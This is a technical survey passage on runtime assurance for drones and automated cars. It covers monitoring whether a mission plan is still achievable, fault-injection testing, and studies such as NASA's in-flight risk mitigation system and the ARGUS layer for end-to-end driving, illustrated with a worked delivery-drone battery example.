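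A controller that knows where other aircraft are going can take shorter detours without reducing separation. In encounters studied by Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, with one equipped aircraft, a 1-second delay and no sensor errors, ACAS Xu added an average of 4.8 km to the distance flown and kept the aircraft 1.9 km apart at their closest. The controller that used destinations added 2.1 km and kept them 3.3 km apart. The benefit depends on aircraft announcing their routes truthfully and following them, which an operator cannot expect of a lost hobby drone or of an attacker who broadcasts false positions.

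## Monitoring whether the plan can still be achieved

The delivery drone's second requirement is that its plan stays achievable. This depends on the rest of the flight, including commands the planner has not issued yet, whereas separation depends on the next half minute or so.

### A formal definition

Han, Li and Yin (2025), in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, define the idea for a vehicle that moves in steps:

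x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

Here x is the vehicle's state, u is the command and f is a model of how the vehicle behaves. The task is a formula Φ in signal temporal logic. After step k, the run so far is

- feasible if some sequence of future commands leads to a complete run that satisfies Φ
- violated if no sequence does.

A run can become unable to meet its task before anything visibly goes wrong. In one example, a robot has six seconds to visit one square region and to begin a two-second stay in another. It can move at most one unit per second along each axis, and the regions run from 3 to 5 and from 6 to 8 on both axes. If the robot starts at (0, 0) and moves diagonally at full speed, it reaches the nearer region after three seconds and the farther one after six. If it waits for one second first, it can no longer reach the farther region in time, so the task is already impossible even though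 no deadline has passed.

Han and colleagues prove that their monitor never raises a false alarm or misses a violation. The proof assumes that the model f is exact, so a gust of wind that f leaves out can still make a feasible run fail. "Feasible" means only that a good sequence of commands exists, and a faulty planner may not find it.

For the delivery drone, the energy needed in watt-hours is

20 + P × d / (3600 × g)

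where P is the power draw in watts, d is the distance to go in metres and g is the speed over the ground in metres per second. With 9 km to go in still air, this gives 120 Wh, which is 10 Wh less than the battery holds.

Achievability differs from three properties that engineers also monitor:

- **Following the plan.** A gust that pushes the drone 200 m sideways adds only about 2 m to a 9 km flight. A drone exactly on its route may have too little charge to finish.
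- **Optimality.** If a shorter route opens up, the present plan is no longer the best one, but it still works.
- **Immediate safety.** A drone hovering in clear air, far from other traffic, may have no way left to reach the customer.

The monitor should check separately whether the drone can still deliver the parcel and whether it can still land safely anywhere, because having nowhere safe to land is an emergency, unlike a missed delivery.

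### Carrying a plan's conditions forward

Planning software can work out in advance what each step of a plan depends on. Fritz and McIlraith, in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution*, formalise a method that goes back at least to PLANEX, a system from 1972:

1. Start from the goal and work out what must hold before the last action, so that the action is possible and achieves the goal.
2. Repeat this for each earlier action, and store every condition with its step.
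3. During execution, find the latest step whose condition holds in the actual state, and continue from there.
4. If no step's condition holds, make a new plan.

The monitor looks for the latest usable step, so it skips steps whose results a lucky event has already produced and repeats steps whose results have been lost. The delivery drone must have 20 Wh left at landing, which means it needs 53 Wh with 3 km to go, 87 Wh with 6 km to go and 120 Wh at the start.

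If these conditions fail, the plan they test is invalid, but a different plan may still reach the goal. The monitor therefore needs a planner or some other search to determine whether the goal is out of reach.

Fritz and McIlraith extend the method to check whether a plan is still optimal by also storing the alternatives that the planner rejected. When a fact changes, the monitor recalculates only the conditions that involve it. They tested this on 2,574 cases from a shopping and delivery problem, each with one fact altered. The check was about 200 times faster than replanning on average. It confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases, found it invalid in 105 (4%) and triggered replanning in the other 684. Replanning produced the same plan in 340 of those. A system that replanned after every change would therefore waste most of its effort.

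*A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) applies similar ideas to unmanned helicopters at Linköping University, intended to deliver food and medicine after a disaster. Some conditions apply throughout a mission and others only from a particular step. For example, when a helicopter picks up a box with its electromagnet, the magnet must grip the box within five seconds and hold it for at least one second.

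The system can derive some conditions to monitor from the plan. For example, picking up a box attaches it to the helicopter, releasing the box requires it to be attached, and no step in between changes that. The monitor therefore checks the attachment throughout the flight and can report a dropped box immediately, instead of when the helicopter arrives without it. Kvarnström and colleagues prefer this to comparing every predicted state with the actual one, because many differences do not harm the plan. Designers choose which derived conditions to monitor, since sensing some of them takes a lot of resources.

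The checks took little computing power. Even in the worst case, 5% of a 1.4 GHz processor could handle 125 copies of a simple timing condition at ten readings a second. When a condition fails, the system runs any emergency procedure, revises its assumptions and plans again from scratch. For instance, a helicopter that cannot take off with a loaded carrier changes its estimate of how many boxes it can lift. The team tested the system in real flights and in simulations that used the flight hardware, but the deliveries took place only in simulation because the winch was unfinished.

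### Checking the assumptions behind a plan

Some planning tools generate a controller with a mathematical guarantee that it will complete the mission if certain assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the controller may keep running and report success. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure.

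In one mission, a drone searches for a missing person. The plan treats an area as searched once the drone has photographed it, which assumes that the picture covers the whole area. If the drone tilts or drifts while the camera is working, it may miss part of the area. The monitor therefore checks that the drone stays near its target point and tilts by no more than about 3 degrees until the camera has finished. It logs any violation so that people can see after the flight which areas the drone may not have covered.

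In their other mission, a fixed-wing drone patrols three locations, and the monitor predicts failures early enough to act on them. It simulates the flight ahead, using the current wind and the autopilot's own steering rules, and tells the controller to do one of three things:

- If the drone will pass through the target area but far from its centre, try that location again immediately.
- If the drone will miss the area completely, skip it and go to the next one.
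- If the drone will drift too far from its intended position, abandon the mission and land.

In a simulated flight with steadily rising wind, the predicted error on one leg passed 100 m. The controller recalculated the path until it found one that would arrive correctly. When the wind later became too strong, the aircraft returned to the launch point. This single flight shows that the parts work together, but not how often the predictions are right.

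Skipping a location changes the goal from the original patrol, which the drone can no longer complete, to a smaller one. The operator has to decide before the flight which parts of a mission are optional, because the monitor has no basis for choosing.

### Plans that survive K failures

A plan may be achievable now and still depend on every remaining step going well. Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, measure how much can go wrong. A state is 0-resilient if at least one plan leads from it to the goal. For K of 1 or more, a state is K-resilient if the vehicle is already at the goal, or if it has an action that meets two conditions:

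- If the action succeeds, the new state is also K-resilient.
- If the action fails, the present state is still (K − 1)-resilient without that action.

A K-resilient plan passes only through K-resilient states. Suppose a traveller can reach the goal from one town by car, by train, or by driving to a second town and taking its only train. The first town is 2-resilient because the traveller can still reach the goal after two failures. The second is 0-resilient because it has no other route if its train fails.

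Finding such plans quickly becomes difficult. Aineto and colleagues ran their planner on 136 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory for each:

| Failures to survive (K) | Found a plan | Proved that none exists | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 7 | 44 |
| 2 | 41 | 9 | 86 |
| 3 | 21 | 8 | 107 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 118 |

The definition assumes that a failed action leaves the world unchanged, which is rarely true in flight. If the drone flies 3 km to the alternate pad and finds it occupied, it has used 33 Wh and has about 97 Wh left. It can use 77 Wh of that before landing, enough to fly 6.9 km in still air. The diversion can therefore still succeed only if another landing place is within 6.9 km of the occupied pad. Designers could apply the same definition to drones if they included the battery's remaining energy in the state and subtracted the energy each failed action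 uses.

### Letting long-term safety lapse

A monitor that intervenes whenever it can't confirm that the long-term plan is still achievable may intervene far too often. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with two checks on a car driven by a neural network. The long-term check uses a formula, proved in advance, to determine whether the car can still reach its next waypoint within the desired range of speeds. The short-term check calculates every position the car could reach in the near future and looks for overlap with obstacles or the edge of the track.

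| Zone | Short-term check | Long-term check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Passes | Passes | The neural network drives |
| Yellow | Passes | Fails | The neural network keeps driving, and the system prepares a state to return to |
| Red | Fails | Either result | The backup steers towards the prepared state |

In the yellow zone, the system tries commands close to the last one that passed both checks and stores a resulting state that would also pass both. If the car enters the red zone, the backup can use that stored state as its target.

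In a racing simulator, the neural network drove well around an L-shaped track. The long-term check still raised repeated alarms, while the short-term check raised none, so a design that switched to the backup at every long-term alarm would have interrupted good driving. On two other tracks, the neural network alone ran off the road, but the combined system stayed on it. The method's search may not find a state to return to, and even if it does, the backup only gets as close to that state as it can.

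Lin and colleagues attribute the unnecessary alarms to a simplified model that ignores wheel slip, among other effects. If a goal is truly unachievable, no later command can make it achievable again, so a lapse that ends by itself means the check was too cautious or conditions outside the model improved. Tolerating a lapse is reasonable for steering, where the car can correct a small deviation, but riskier for energy, because a drone can't regain the charge it uses while it waits.

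### The delivery drone in a headwind

Suppose a 5 m/s headwind sets in with 9 km to go. The drone still flies at 15 m/s through the air, but covers only 10 m of ground each second. If the wind also blows against it on the way to the alternate pad, the energy requirements change as follows:

| Destination | Still air | 5 m/s headwind |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, 9 km away | 120 Wh | 170 Wh |
| Alternate pad, 3 km away | 53 Wh | 70 Wh |

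The drone has 130 Wh, so at this speed it can't make the delivery. The four functions apply as follows.

The monitor has to measure ground speed to detect the problem. The motors still draw 600 W and the battery drains at the planned rate, so a monitor that measured only the battery would not detect it at first. The monitor also has to check other airspeeds before it rules out the delivery. At an airspeed of 20 m/s, the flight would take 600 seconds again, and the drone could complete it if the motors drew no more than 660 W. The power they would draw depends on the aircraft, so engineers need to measure it at different speeds beforehand.

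For protection, the safety layer reserves the 70 Wh needed to reach the alternate pad and blocks any command that would use part of it. The other 60 Wh would let the drone hold its position for 360 seconds, assuming hovering also takes 600 W. If the battery estimate might be 10% (13 Wh) too high, the safe holding time falls to 282 seconds.

The drone could wait for the wind to drop, but not for the full 360 seconds. The delivery needs 120 Wh even in still air, and after one minute of holding the drone would have less than that left, so it could complete the delivery only with a tailwind. It should therefore wait for a minute at most and then fly to the alternate pad.

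The drone recovers by resuming the delivery after a battery change. It can also resume in flight if the wind reading turns out to be wrong, but the planner regains authority only after a new calculation shows that the drone has enough energy, plus a margin.

### When keeping separation defeats the plan

Now suppose the air is still, but the drone has to make a 90-second detour to keep its separation from other traffic. The detour uses 15 Wh and the margin is only 10 Wh, so the drone would reach the customer with 15 Wh in the battery instead of the required 20, which makes the delivery unachievable.

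The detour may still be the right choice. It leaves the drone with 115 Wh, more than twice what the alternate pad requires if the pad is still about 3 km away, so nobody is in danger. But the system should look for a manoeuvre that uses less energy before giving up the delivery. Any detour that adds less than 60 seconds preserves the delivery, and if the drone acts well before the trigger distance, a small change of speed may be enough.

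The margin also has to last for the whole flight. Three encounters that each cost 20 seconds use all of it, even though each detour looks affordable by itself. The monitor should therefore recalculate achievability for every proposed manoeuvre and prefer the options in this order:

1. Keep separation and the delivery.
2. Keep separation and a safe landing place, and give up the delivery.
3. If every option breaks a safety requirement, break the one that engineers have ranked as least serious.

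In the last case, for example, a drone might be flying to the alternate pad with 55 Wh, just above the 53 Wh it needs, including its reserve. Another aircraft crosses its path, and waiting for it would take 30 seconds and 5 Wh. The drone would then land with about 17 Wh, 3 Wh below the reserve. That seems clearly better than passing too close to the aircraft, since the full reserve is enough for two minutes of flight. However, a monitor that treats both the reserve and the separation distance as absolute limits would find no acceptable command.

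Balachandran and colleagues built the same priority into ICAROUS, which resolves every conflict before it returns to the mission.

### A test of mission-level monitoring

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, published in June 2026, tests whether checking that the plan is still achievable helps when the planner is faulty. A simulated car on a motorway has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. The researchers injected faults into the planner's commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or lose too much time. Such commands may not cause a collision, in which case an ordinary safety monitor would not stop them.

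The proposed monitor predicts the car's state several steps ahead, assuming the car keeps following the current command. It accepts the command only if every predicted state is safe and the mission can still be completed from it. Otherwise, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

The study compared six configurations in 108 runs each:

| Configuration | Mission success | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Fallbacks per run | Time per step |
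|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 | 0 ms |
| Mission check on the current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 | 0.003 ms |
| Safety prediction only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 | 0.075 ms |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 | 9.6 ms |
| Simplex with safety checks only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 | 12.2 ms |
| Safety and mission prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 | 0.080 ms |

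Each success rate is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so the improvement from 44% to 73% is too large to put down to chance. But the three configurations that check only safety had no information about checkpoints or fuel, so their detection rate was bound to be zero. The comparison with the current-state mission check is more informative, because it shows that prediction accounts for the gain. That monitor detected many faults and intervened about 30 times per run, but it usually acted too late to improve the success rate.

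The result also held in a smaller test with a learned planner. In 36 runs, a neural network completed 28% of missions on its own, 25% with a safety-only Simplex layer and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

Success rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, but only to 73% with eight. The paper recommends four steps as the best compromise, but it has too little data on false rejections to support a choice. Without injected faults, the monitor rejected 1% of feasible commands at one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight, with no clear trend. The success rates in this fault-free test were all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs for each setting.

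In all 30 failed runs that the paper analyses, the fallback took over but didn't prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the car failed a platform safety requirement, which covers collisions and leaving the road. Detection was late or absent in only 9 runs. The researchers conclude that the monitor needs a stronger fallback and the ability to replan. The comparison doesn't include safety failures for the other five configurations, so slowing down in dense traffic may have caused some of the 24. The fallback also lacks the proof of safety that a Simplex backup needs.

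The time per step, 0.08 ms, is negligible for a car, but it comes from a simple simulator. Predicting a real car's fuel use and route through traffic would take longer.

### Achievability for a fleet

Several drones can achieve a mission that one drone would probably fail. Gaiewski and colleagues simulated fleets that had to survey every square of an area, with some risk of losing a drone in each. The drones could not communicate in flight, so each drone's data counted only if that drone returned.

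Under the efficient strategy, each drone surveys a different part of the area and all must return. With three drones, the chance of success is 0.733 × 0.961 × 0.971, or 68%. Under the robust strategy, every drone surveys the whole area by a different route, and only one has to return. Each route is riskier, with a success rate of about 71%, but the chance that all three drones fail is only 0.288 × 0.288 × 0.294, or 2.4%. The resilient strategy starts like the efficient one, then sends the surviving drones to repeat the routes of those lost.

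| Drones | Efficient | Robust | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 68% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 64% | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Adding drones to the efficient plan makes it worse, because a single loss makes the mission unachievable. The robust and resilient strategies succeed almost equally often, but the resilient strategy loses fewer drones. On ten altered versions of the map, it lost 0.7 to 0.8 drones on average, while the robust strategy lost 1.8 to 2.7.

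With the altered map, the robust strategy also needed five or six drones for 99% success instead of four. Gaiewski and colleagues take this as evidence that the risk map has to be accurate, but part of the effect probably comes from how they altered it. They changed each square's risk by up to 2 percentage points in either direction but never let it fall below 0.1%, so the safest squares could become much riskier but hardly any safer.

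The calculations treat losses as independent, but they would not be in a storm over the whole area. They also assume that every drone has enough energy for its route and that surviving drones can leave again without delay. A fleet monitor would have to check those two assumptions before counting on a spare drone to finish the mission.

### When the answer comes too late

Checking one formula for the alternate pad takes microseconds, but searching every possible continuation can take longer than the vehicle has. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022) warn in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that a monitor that solves the whole problem during operation may not answer in time, especially for complicated vehicles and long tasks. Repairing the old plan may not save time either, because it can be as hard as planning from scratch, according to a proof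 cited by Fritz and McIlraith.

Before the vehicle operates, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, calculating for each step the set of states from which the vehicle can still succeed. During operation, the monitor only has to check whether the vehicle's state is in the set for the current step. Han and colleagues use the same approach for more complex tasks, but acknowledge that calculating the sets remains hard when the vehicle's behaviour is highly nonlinear and the task is long. The sets also become outdated if something changes that the model treats as fixed, such as the wind or the position of a pad.

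The monitor can also check less often. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) uses such sets in a monitor that determines when to take its next measurement. The delivery drone's 10 Wh margin would last 60 seconds at 600 W even if the drone made no progress, so the monitor doesn't have to check five times a second. It does have to start checking again if the power draw jumps or the drone begins a detour.

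When no exact answer is available, two quick estimates can often determine whether the delivery is achievable. The optimistic estimate is the energy needed to fly a straight route in the most favourable wind in the forecast. If the drone has less than this, the delivery is unachievable. The cautious estimate is the energy needed to fly a known route in the worst wind in the forecast. If the drone has at least this much, the delivery is achievable. With a forecast between still air and a 5 m/s headwind, the two estimates are 120 and 170 Wh. The drone has 130 Wh, so the verdict is "unknown" until the monitor has better wind data or a longer search finishes.

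Treating every unknown as a failure would cause many needless diversions. In Aineto and colleagues' tests at K = 1, the planner gave no answer for 44 problems and found a plan for 85 of the 92 it did answer. The unanswered problems may be harder, so that ratio may not apply to them, but running out of time does not prove that no plan exists.

When the monitor can't confirm an outcome, the right default depends on what the drone would lose. If the monitor can't confirm that the delivery is achievable, the drone can continue while the search runs, because five more seconds of flight use less than 1 Wh. If the monitor can't confirm that a landing place will stay within reach, the drone should assume that it won't and take the last confirmed contingency. It must do so while it still has enough energy to complete the contingency, even if the search for a better plan is unfinished.

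## Testing against failures

Failures are rare in normal operation, so engineers test an assurance layer by causing them on purpose, a method called fault injection. If one flight in 1,000 has a fault, as in the earlier example, a test team would need about 100,000 ordinary flights to see 100 faults, but only 100 flights with fault injection.

### Building the test

The team starts by listing faults. For the delivery drone, the list might include a current sensor that reads too low, a frozen position, a dead motor and a lost radio link. The team also gives each fault a size and a starting time, because a lost link matters much more halfway through a detour than in clear air.

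Engineers can inject faults into a simulator, a real vehicle or recorded data. In *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, Ancel, Young and colleagues describe a NASA tool that edits flight logs. The tester picks a variable, such as the number of satellites in view, then enters a new value and the time after take-off when it applies. The edited log then plays through the same type of computer that the drone carries.

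Faults can also occur together, and two of them may call for opposite responses. For example, a drone with a low battery should land, but one close to a building should stop and hover. Ten faults can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, without counting variations in size or timing. NASA's team limited its tests to 92 cases by treating navigation, the two radio links, the research computers' power and control of the aircraft as independent of each other. The first run exposed a design error, and all 92 cases passed after the team fixed it. The assumption of independence is reasonable for checking the software's logic, but on a real drone one loose connector could disturb several of the five parts at once.

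The team then runs every case twice, with and without the assurance layer, keeping the wind, traffic and fault the same. Suppose 200 pairs of runs with the delivery drone gave these results:

| | Safe with the layer | Violation with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without the layer | 156 | 4 |
| Violation without the layer | 28 | 12 |

Violations fall by 60%, from 40 to 16. Comparing the pairs also shows that the layer prevented 28 violations and caused 4, which can't be worked out from the two totals. Some runs should contain no fault so that the team can count needless takeovers.

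### Measuring each function

| Function | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Detect | Delay from the start of the fault to the alarm, share of faults missed, false alarms per flight |
| Protect | Violations prevented, violations caused, smallest margin reached |
| Respond | Whether the chosen contingency was achievable, and how much worse it was than the best one available |
| Recover | Depth and length of the performance loss, share of the loss regained, number of repeat takeovers |

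With a simulator, the team can judge a response fairly by returning to the moment of decision, trying every contingency and comparing the outcomes. If the drone landed in a street when it could have reached the alternate pad, the response was poor even if nobody was hurt.

Each function's success rate should be calculated only from the faults that reach it. Suppose a team injects 100 faults. The monitor detects 90, the layer keeps the drone safe in 81 of those, and the drone returns to normal operation in 54 of the 81. The overall success rate is 54%, but the separate rates are 90% for detection, 90% for protection and 67% for recovery, so recovery needs the most work. As the mission-level driving study showed, a monitor can detect many faults without improving the success rate.

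Testers also have to agree on what each function means. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) groups the functions of a resilience module under protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists a permanent override as recovery, but the definitions used here make it a response.

### The area under a performance curve

Researchers often summarise a disruption by plotting performance over time and measuring the area under the curve. For the delivery drone, performance could be its progress towards the customer as a percentage of the planned rate. Suppose a fault cuts this from 100% to 40% for 20 seconds. Performance then climbs steadily to 90% over the next 20 seconds and stays there. Over the first minute, the area is

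40 × 20 + 65 × 20 + 90 × 20 = 3,900 percent-seconds

where 65 is the average during the climb. A drone without a fault would score 6,000, so this one scores 65%. The loss is 60 points deep and stops shrinking after 40 seconds, by which time the drone has regained 50 of the 60 points, or 83%.

A drone that drops to 65% and stays there also has an area of 3,900 and a score of 65%, although it has regained nothing. Over two minutes, its score would still be 65% but the other drone's would be 77.5%, so the ranking depends on how long the tester measures. A missed detection can also lead to a high score. A drone whose monitor misses an oncoming aircraft keeps flying at full speed and scores 100%, even if the two pass 10 m apart.

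Published results show the same problem. *Automated Vehicle Lane Centering System Requirements Informed by Resilience Engineering* scores resistance (how well a system holds up during a disturbance) and recovery separately. It compares, in simulation, a conventional lane-centring system with one that also uses roadside sensors. When something hid the lane markings, the system with roadside sensors scored 135% higher on resistance and 11% higher on recovery. In a test with changing speeds, it scored 123% higher on resistance but 6% lower on recovery. Averaging those last two figures gives a gain of almost 60%, which would conceal the weaker recovery.

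*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) tested ten planning methods, most of them built on language models, on 400 tasks for simulated household robots. It calculated recovery cost by adding up the extra planning, movement and risk between the moment a robot leaves its normal course and the moment it returns, then dividing the total by the work that remained when the trouble began. Reflexion and CoPAL completed similar shares of tasks, 56.3% and 55.8%, but Reflexion's recovery cost was almost five times as high, at 57.3 compared with 11.9.

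Recovery cost alone would be just as misleading. The method with the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, completed only 38.5% of its tasks. Improving one measure can also worsen the other. A change meant to help robots cope with heavy stress raised task completion from 83% to 92% but nearly tripled the recovery cost. The results support using separate measures, but they provide little evidence about safe recovery in a vehicle because the tasks were household chores and a language model helped judge progress.

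### NASA's in-flight risk mitigation system

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown one of the more complete assurance layers on a small drone. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe how it works alongside a commercial autopilot on an eight-rotor aircraft:

1. Hazard monitors check the battery, motors, satellite navigation, pilot's radio link, distance to obstacles and position within the geofence.
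2. A risk assessment recommends a contingency for each hazard. For a possible loss of control, it predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the chance of injuring someone there, allowing for people who are indoors.
3. A selection function picks the most urgent recommendation.
4. An autopilot monitor confirms that the autopilot can carry out the command in its present state.

| Hazard | Trigger in the tests | Contingency | Priority |
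|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 m uncertainty | Land at once | 1 |
| Low battery | Under 200 seconds of flight left | Land at once | 1 |
| Lost pilot radio link | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle too close | Under 50 feet (15 m) | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control | Combination of likelihood and people below | Continue, fly to the landing point or land at once | Depends on the action |

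Between August 2021 and July 2022, the team made 61 flights in which the system only logged its decisions. In 54 more flights, up to October 2023, the system sent its commands to the autopilot. The test range had no tall buildings or crowds, so the engineers added virtual ones.

Ancel, Young and colleagues report a logging flight from March 2022 in detail. It had seven test points, some with one hazard and some with several:

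| Point | Conditions | Selected action |
|---|---|---|
| A | High simulated wind, people below | Fly to the landing point |
| B | Building nearby but beyond 50 feet, people sheltered by a roof | Continue |
| C | Building within 50 feet | Hover |
| D | Building within 50 feet, low battery | Land at once |
| E | Building within 50 feet, low battery, dense crowd, geofence crossed | Land at once |
| F | Low battery, one motor above its warning speed | Land at once |
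| G | Building within 50 feet, low battery | Land at once |

Every choice followed the rules. However, the low-battery warning lasted from D to the end and ranked at least as high as everything else, so the last four points are closer to one test than to four. The battery estimate used for that warning still needed calibration.

Ancel, Moore and colleagues analyse two of the later flights. On one, the system intervened four times, twice for a single hazard and twice for simultaneous hazards. On the other, it intervened six times, once for simultaneous hazards. All ten actions matched the priority list.

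The flights are good evidence that the parts work together in the air and that the selection function follows its rules. They are much weaker evidence about detection. The virtual buildings were in the monitor's database before take-off, so the flights could not show how often it would miss a real crane that nobody had mapped. The engineers also didn't damage the motors or the autopilot. They set the wind to a constant 8 m/s, which was enough for the software to rate a loss of control as probable. The system produced new outputs at least once a second, but some delays are longer by design. For example, it declares the autopilot failed after more than 10 seconds without its regular signal, during which the delivery drone would cover 150 m.

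The flights also didn't test whether the contingencies were good. At one point, the system ordered the drone to land immediately while it was over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings. The order was correct under the rules, since a drone about to lose control should not stay above people, but it sent the drone down towards the people the order was supposed to protect. Comparing this landing with the other contingencies from the same moment would show whether flying clear first was safer.

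After each intervention, the pilot handled recovery by taking control, flying past the hazard and switching the system back on. In the design, the autopilot monitor requires healthy navigation, valid waypoints and the pilot's permission before a return to the planned route. The flights don't show what would happen if the system had to determine without the pilot that a hazard was over.

### ARGUS and end-to-end driving

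An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network to turn camera images into a planned path, so engineers have no separate perception or planning stage to inspect. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *ARGUS* (2025), added an assurance layer to three such systems, TCP, UniAD and VAD. It has three parts:

- The hazard monitor predicts three seconds of movement for the car and everything around it. It flags likely collisions, missed stop signals and stalling, which means standing still for no valid reason.
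- The takeover gate passes the network's path to the car unless hazards persist. For collisions and stop signals, it acts when four of the last five checks flag a hazard. It returns control after 20 clear checks in a row.
- The hazard mitigator plans a route around fixed obstacles. It sets the speed with a standard car-following formula, treating stop signs and anything the car might hit as if they were vehicles ahead.

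The main test used 220 short simulated routes full of hazards. Success means finishing a route in time with no violation.

| Driving system | Success alone | Success with ARGUS | Success with ARGUS and perfect perception | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km with ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% | 33% | 39% | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| UniAD | 14% | 40% | 52% | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| VAD | 17% | 39% | 45% | 10.7 | 5.2 |

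Success more than doubled for all three. The published headline figure, a 150% improvement in driving score, is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on 20 much longer ones. On the longer routes, the original scores were all below 1 out of 100, and no version finished a route without a violation.

The separate measures help locate the weak function. On average, a takeover preceded 94% of violations, yet collisions on the short routes fell by only 51%. Giving the monitor perfect information about its surroundings raised these figures to 97% and 57%, so missed hazards explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. Either many takeovers come too late or the mitigator often fails to avoid the collision, and better perception would fix neither problem. Stalls fell by 75%, which suggests the rerouting works well when a car is stuck behind something.

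About 36% of takeovers were unnecessary, meaning no violation followed within three seconds. This definition works only if the monitor runs without taking control, because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have justified it.

Wang and colleagues also varied the gate's settings with UniAD on ten routes. Acting on a single warning caught every violation, but only 30% of takeovers were necessary. Requiring four warnings out of five still caught every violation and raised that share to 67%, while requiring eight out of ten missed half of the violations. They also varied how many clear checks the gate waited for before returning control. With waits of 10, 20 and 40 checks, the system succeeded on four, six and five routes respectively. These differences are too small to show which wait is best, though few other studies test it.

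The paper's safety guarantee assumes accurate perception and leaves out sensor faults and control delays. The mitigator's speed formula includes a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. The guarantee doesn't describe the system as tested, since the cars still hit something four or five times per kilometre.

### Health monitoring for a drone traffic system

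A drone in a traffic system also depends on ground services for flight coordination, tracking and weather data. These services come from separate companies, and any of them can fail without the aircraft detecting it. The Federal Aviation Administration paid for a test of software that monitors these services. Synborski and Thierry, who report the results in *Security & Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems*, both work for ResilienX, which makes the software.

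The team chose ten failures and gave each its own test case. Seven concerned service and data quality: an unavailable traffic service, a weakened surveillance sensor, a lost network link, a slow network, a slow data supplier, a silent data supplier and erratic aircraft tracking. The other three concerned security.

In one case, the testers abruptly shut down a traffic service whose last reported status was "available". The service could not report its own crash, so the shared directory would have kept listing it as available. The monitor marked the service as down and recommended moving its flights to another provider, which the staff did by hand. Another case tested detection, response and a simple form of recovery. The testers fed in tracking data that made an aircraft appear to jump around. The monitor proposed a keep-out zone around the aircraft's last known position, an operator approved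 it, and the zone disappeared once the data returned to normal.

The formal test took place in central New York on 8 August 2024 and included 21 flights. Only four of the ten test cases were meant for live flights. All ten passed, as did all 76 system requirements. Earlier rounds of testing had found eight bugs, so they may have been more informative than the formal test.

The results are given only as pass or fail, with no measured delays or error rates. The project set targets, including a detection probability of 90 to 95%, fewer than 5% false reports and a tracking delay below 2 seconds, but left several of them for later work. The actual delay matters because the delivery drone and the oncoming drone get 60 m closer in 2 seconds, which is more than their required separation. Some requirements were also too vague for any result to count as a failure. One that was marked as passed requires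 the monitor to determine the size of a keep-out zone by methods "TBD". The test shows that the software can recognise one example of each failure when that failure happens alone.

### What simulated faults leave out

Ancel, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual city allowed good verification but not full validation. Verification means checking that the system follows its specification, and validation means checking that the specification suits the real world. A virtual building has exact edges, causes no gusts and reflects no satellite signals.

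Injected faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. When a tester edits one motor's speed in a log, the current, temperature and vibration readings stay healthy unless the tester changes them too. A real motor failure would alter all of them and make the aircraft tilt. These extra signs could make the fault easier to detect, or they could set off several monitors at once that recommend conflicting responses.

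Real flights can reveal faults that nobody planned to test. On the second NASA flight, the team expected the drone to come too close to a virtual building, but the telemetry signal weakened first. The autopilot's failsafe turned the drone towards a landing place before the research system needed to act. The pilot stopped it and waited about a minute for the signal to return. Two independent safety functions can therefore conflict over control of the same aircraft. NASA has since begun to study how its system should coordinate with one that avoids other traffic.

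A simulator can also pause until slow software finishes, while real traffic keeps moving. In the ARGUS tests, each frame represented a twentieth of a second, but UniAD took about half a second to process one. If a real car received one verdict for each planned path at that speed, the gate would need about two seconds to collect four warnings, which is most of the three-second prediction. Wang and colleagues consider the layer's extra computing time small, and it is small compared with UniAD's, but all the software together has to be fast enough for the car.

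### Failures that the monitor and primary controller share

Suppose the primary controller fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the assurance layer mishandles 1 in 100 of those failures. If the two are independent, an unhandled failure occurs on 1 flight in 100,000. Now suppose that 10% of the primary's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a shared power supply. The layer then mishandles 10.9% of failures, and the rate rises to about 1 flight in 9,200, nearly eleven times as high. Testers who inject faults only into the primary would miss these shared causes and still estimate 1 in 100,000.

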